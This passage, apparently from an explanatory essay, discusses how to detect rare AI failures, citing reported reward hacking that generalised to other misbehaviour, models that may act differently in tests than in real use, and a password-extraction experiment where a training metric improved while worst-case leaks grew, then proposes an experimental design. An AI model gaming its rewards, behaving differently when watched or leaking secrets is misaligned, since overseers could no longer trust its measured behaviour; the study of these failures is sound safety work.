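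Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was a failure that no existing category covered. A later analysis concluded that an automated search through simulated conversations would have found it before release. Anthropic reported a related problem in November 2025, when a model's reward hacking in training generalised to other misbehaviour. A developer who measured only the reward hacking would have missed the other misbehaviour.

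The simulation looked far more realistic than traditional tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. The simulation therefore lacks the obvious clues that it is a test, though models may still behave differently in it.

Failure rates also varied over time within a single release, often by more than they changed between releases. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A developer who compares last month's failures with this month's could therefore mistake it for an effect of training. Running the old and new models on the same conversations gives a better comparison.

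The simulation can still miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues suggest using a form of importance sampling to estimate them.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies varies the set of training metrics and then compares very rare failures before and after training. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* comes close because it compares different training objectives and measures the worst case. In its main language-model experiment, a model must keep a password secret while users try to extract it. The researchers trained on 33 passwords and held out seven.

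One version of training directly reduced the chance of a leak. Another reduced the error of the Gumbel-tail forecast and blocked updates meant to raise any prompt's risk. Both lowered the highest leak probability on held-out passwords by about 40 orders of magnitude.

Without that rule, and with a fixed division of the training prompts, the squared forecast error still fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. This is direct evidence that a metric can improve in training while the worst failure becomes more likely.

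The same study used a held-out metric to check for leaks that its risk score could miss. The score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model might have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. The researchers therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and in 170 of those the leak came after the first token. Neither trained version leaked it in any sampled reply.

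Testing the effect of several metrics would require a larger experiment:

1. **Fix the measurements in advance.** The researchers choose the training metrics, the held-out metrics, the definition of a failure and a scale of severity. In the running example, the training metrics could be helpfulness, refusals and factuality. Human review and checks by running code could serve as held-out metrics, since they share no judge model with the others.
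2. **Match the training runs.** Every run starts from the same model and uses the same prompts and number of steps. One group trains on a single metric, another on the average of three, and a third on their minimum. A control group trains on ordinary text without any of these rewards. The researchers also compare the groups at similar KL divergences, so that a difference between metrics isn't simply a difference in the amount of optimisation.
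3. **Repeat each run.** If chance differences between runs typically change the failure rate by a factor of two, it takes about eight runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold difference.
4. **Test the same queries before and after.** The queries should include ordinary requests, known risky ones and situations that the training metrics leave out. For each group of queries, the researchers estimate the elicitation probabilities that the top 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% exceed.
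5. **Grade the failures without knowing their source.** Reviewers judge severity without knowing which model wrote the answer.

The researchers must also avoid using the held-out metrics to choose a checkpoint or decide when to stop training.

For the numbers in the example at the start of this section, roughly these samples would give an 80% chance of detecting each change:

| Change to detect | Failures needed | Answers needed |
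|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate falls tenfold | About 11 before and 1 after | 100,000 from each model |
| Risky queries fail half as often | 46 before and 23 after | 4,600 from each model, or 4.6 million if the queries are a random sample |
| Failures become nine times as common in an untested language | About 1 before and 12 after | 12,000 from each model, or 1.2 million if the queries are a random sample |
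| Severe share of failures rises from 10% to 30% | 62 before and 62 after | 560,000 before and 5.6 million after |

Sampling a suspected group directly saves a lot of work, but the researchers have to suspect the right group, so they should add a large random sample, which could reveal failures that nobody expected.

Importance sampling and ALE could reduce these numbers, though both can miss kinds of failure that their altered models seldom produce. Gumbel-tail forecasts could estimate even rarer failures, but training can change the tail's shape, and with it the size of the forecast error. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the forecast was too low for all 11 models tested on toxic prompts from real users. The researchers would need to check every estimate against direct counts of moderately rare failures.

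Measuring severity would require more answers than measuring any other result. If the researchers combined the failures from eight runs in a group, each trained model would have to give about 700,000 answers, or about 22 million across all 32 runs.
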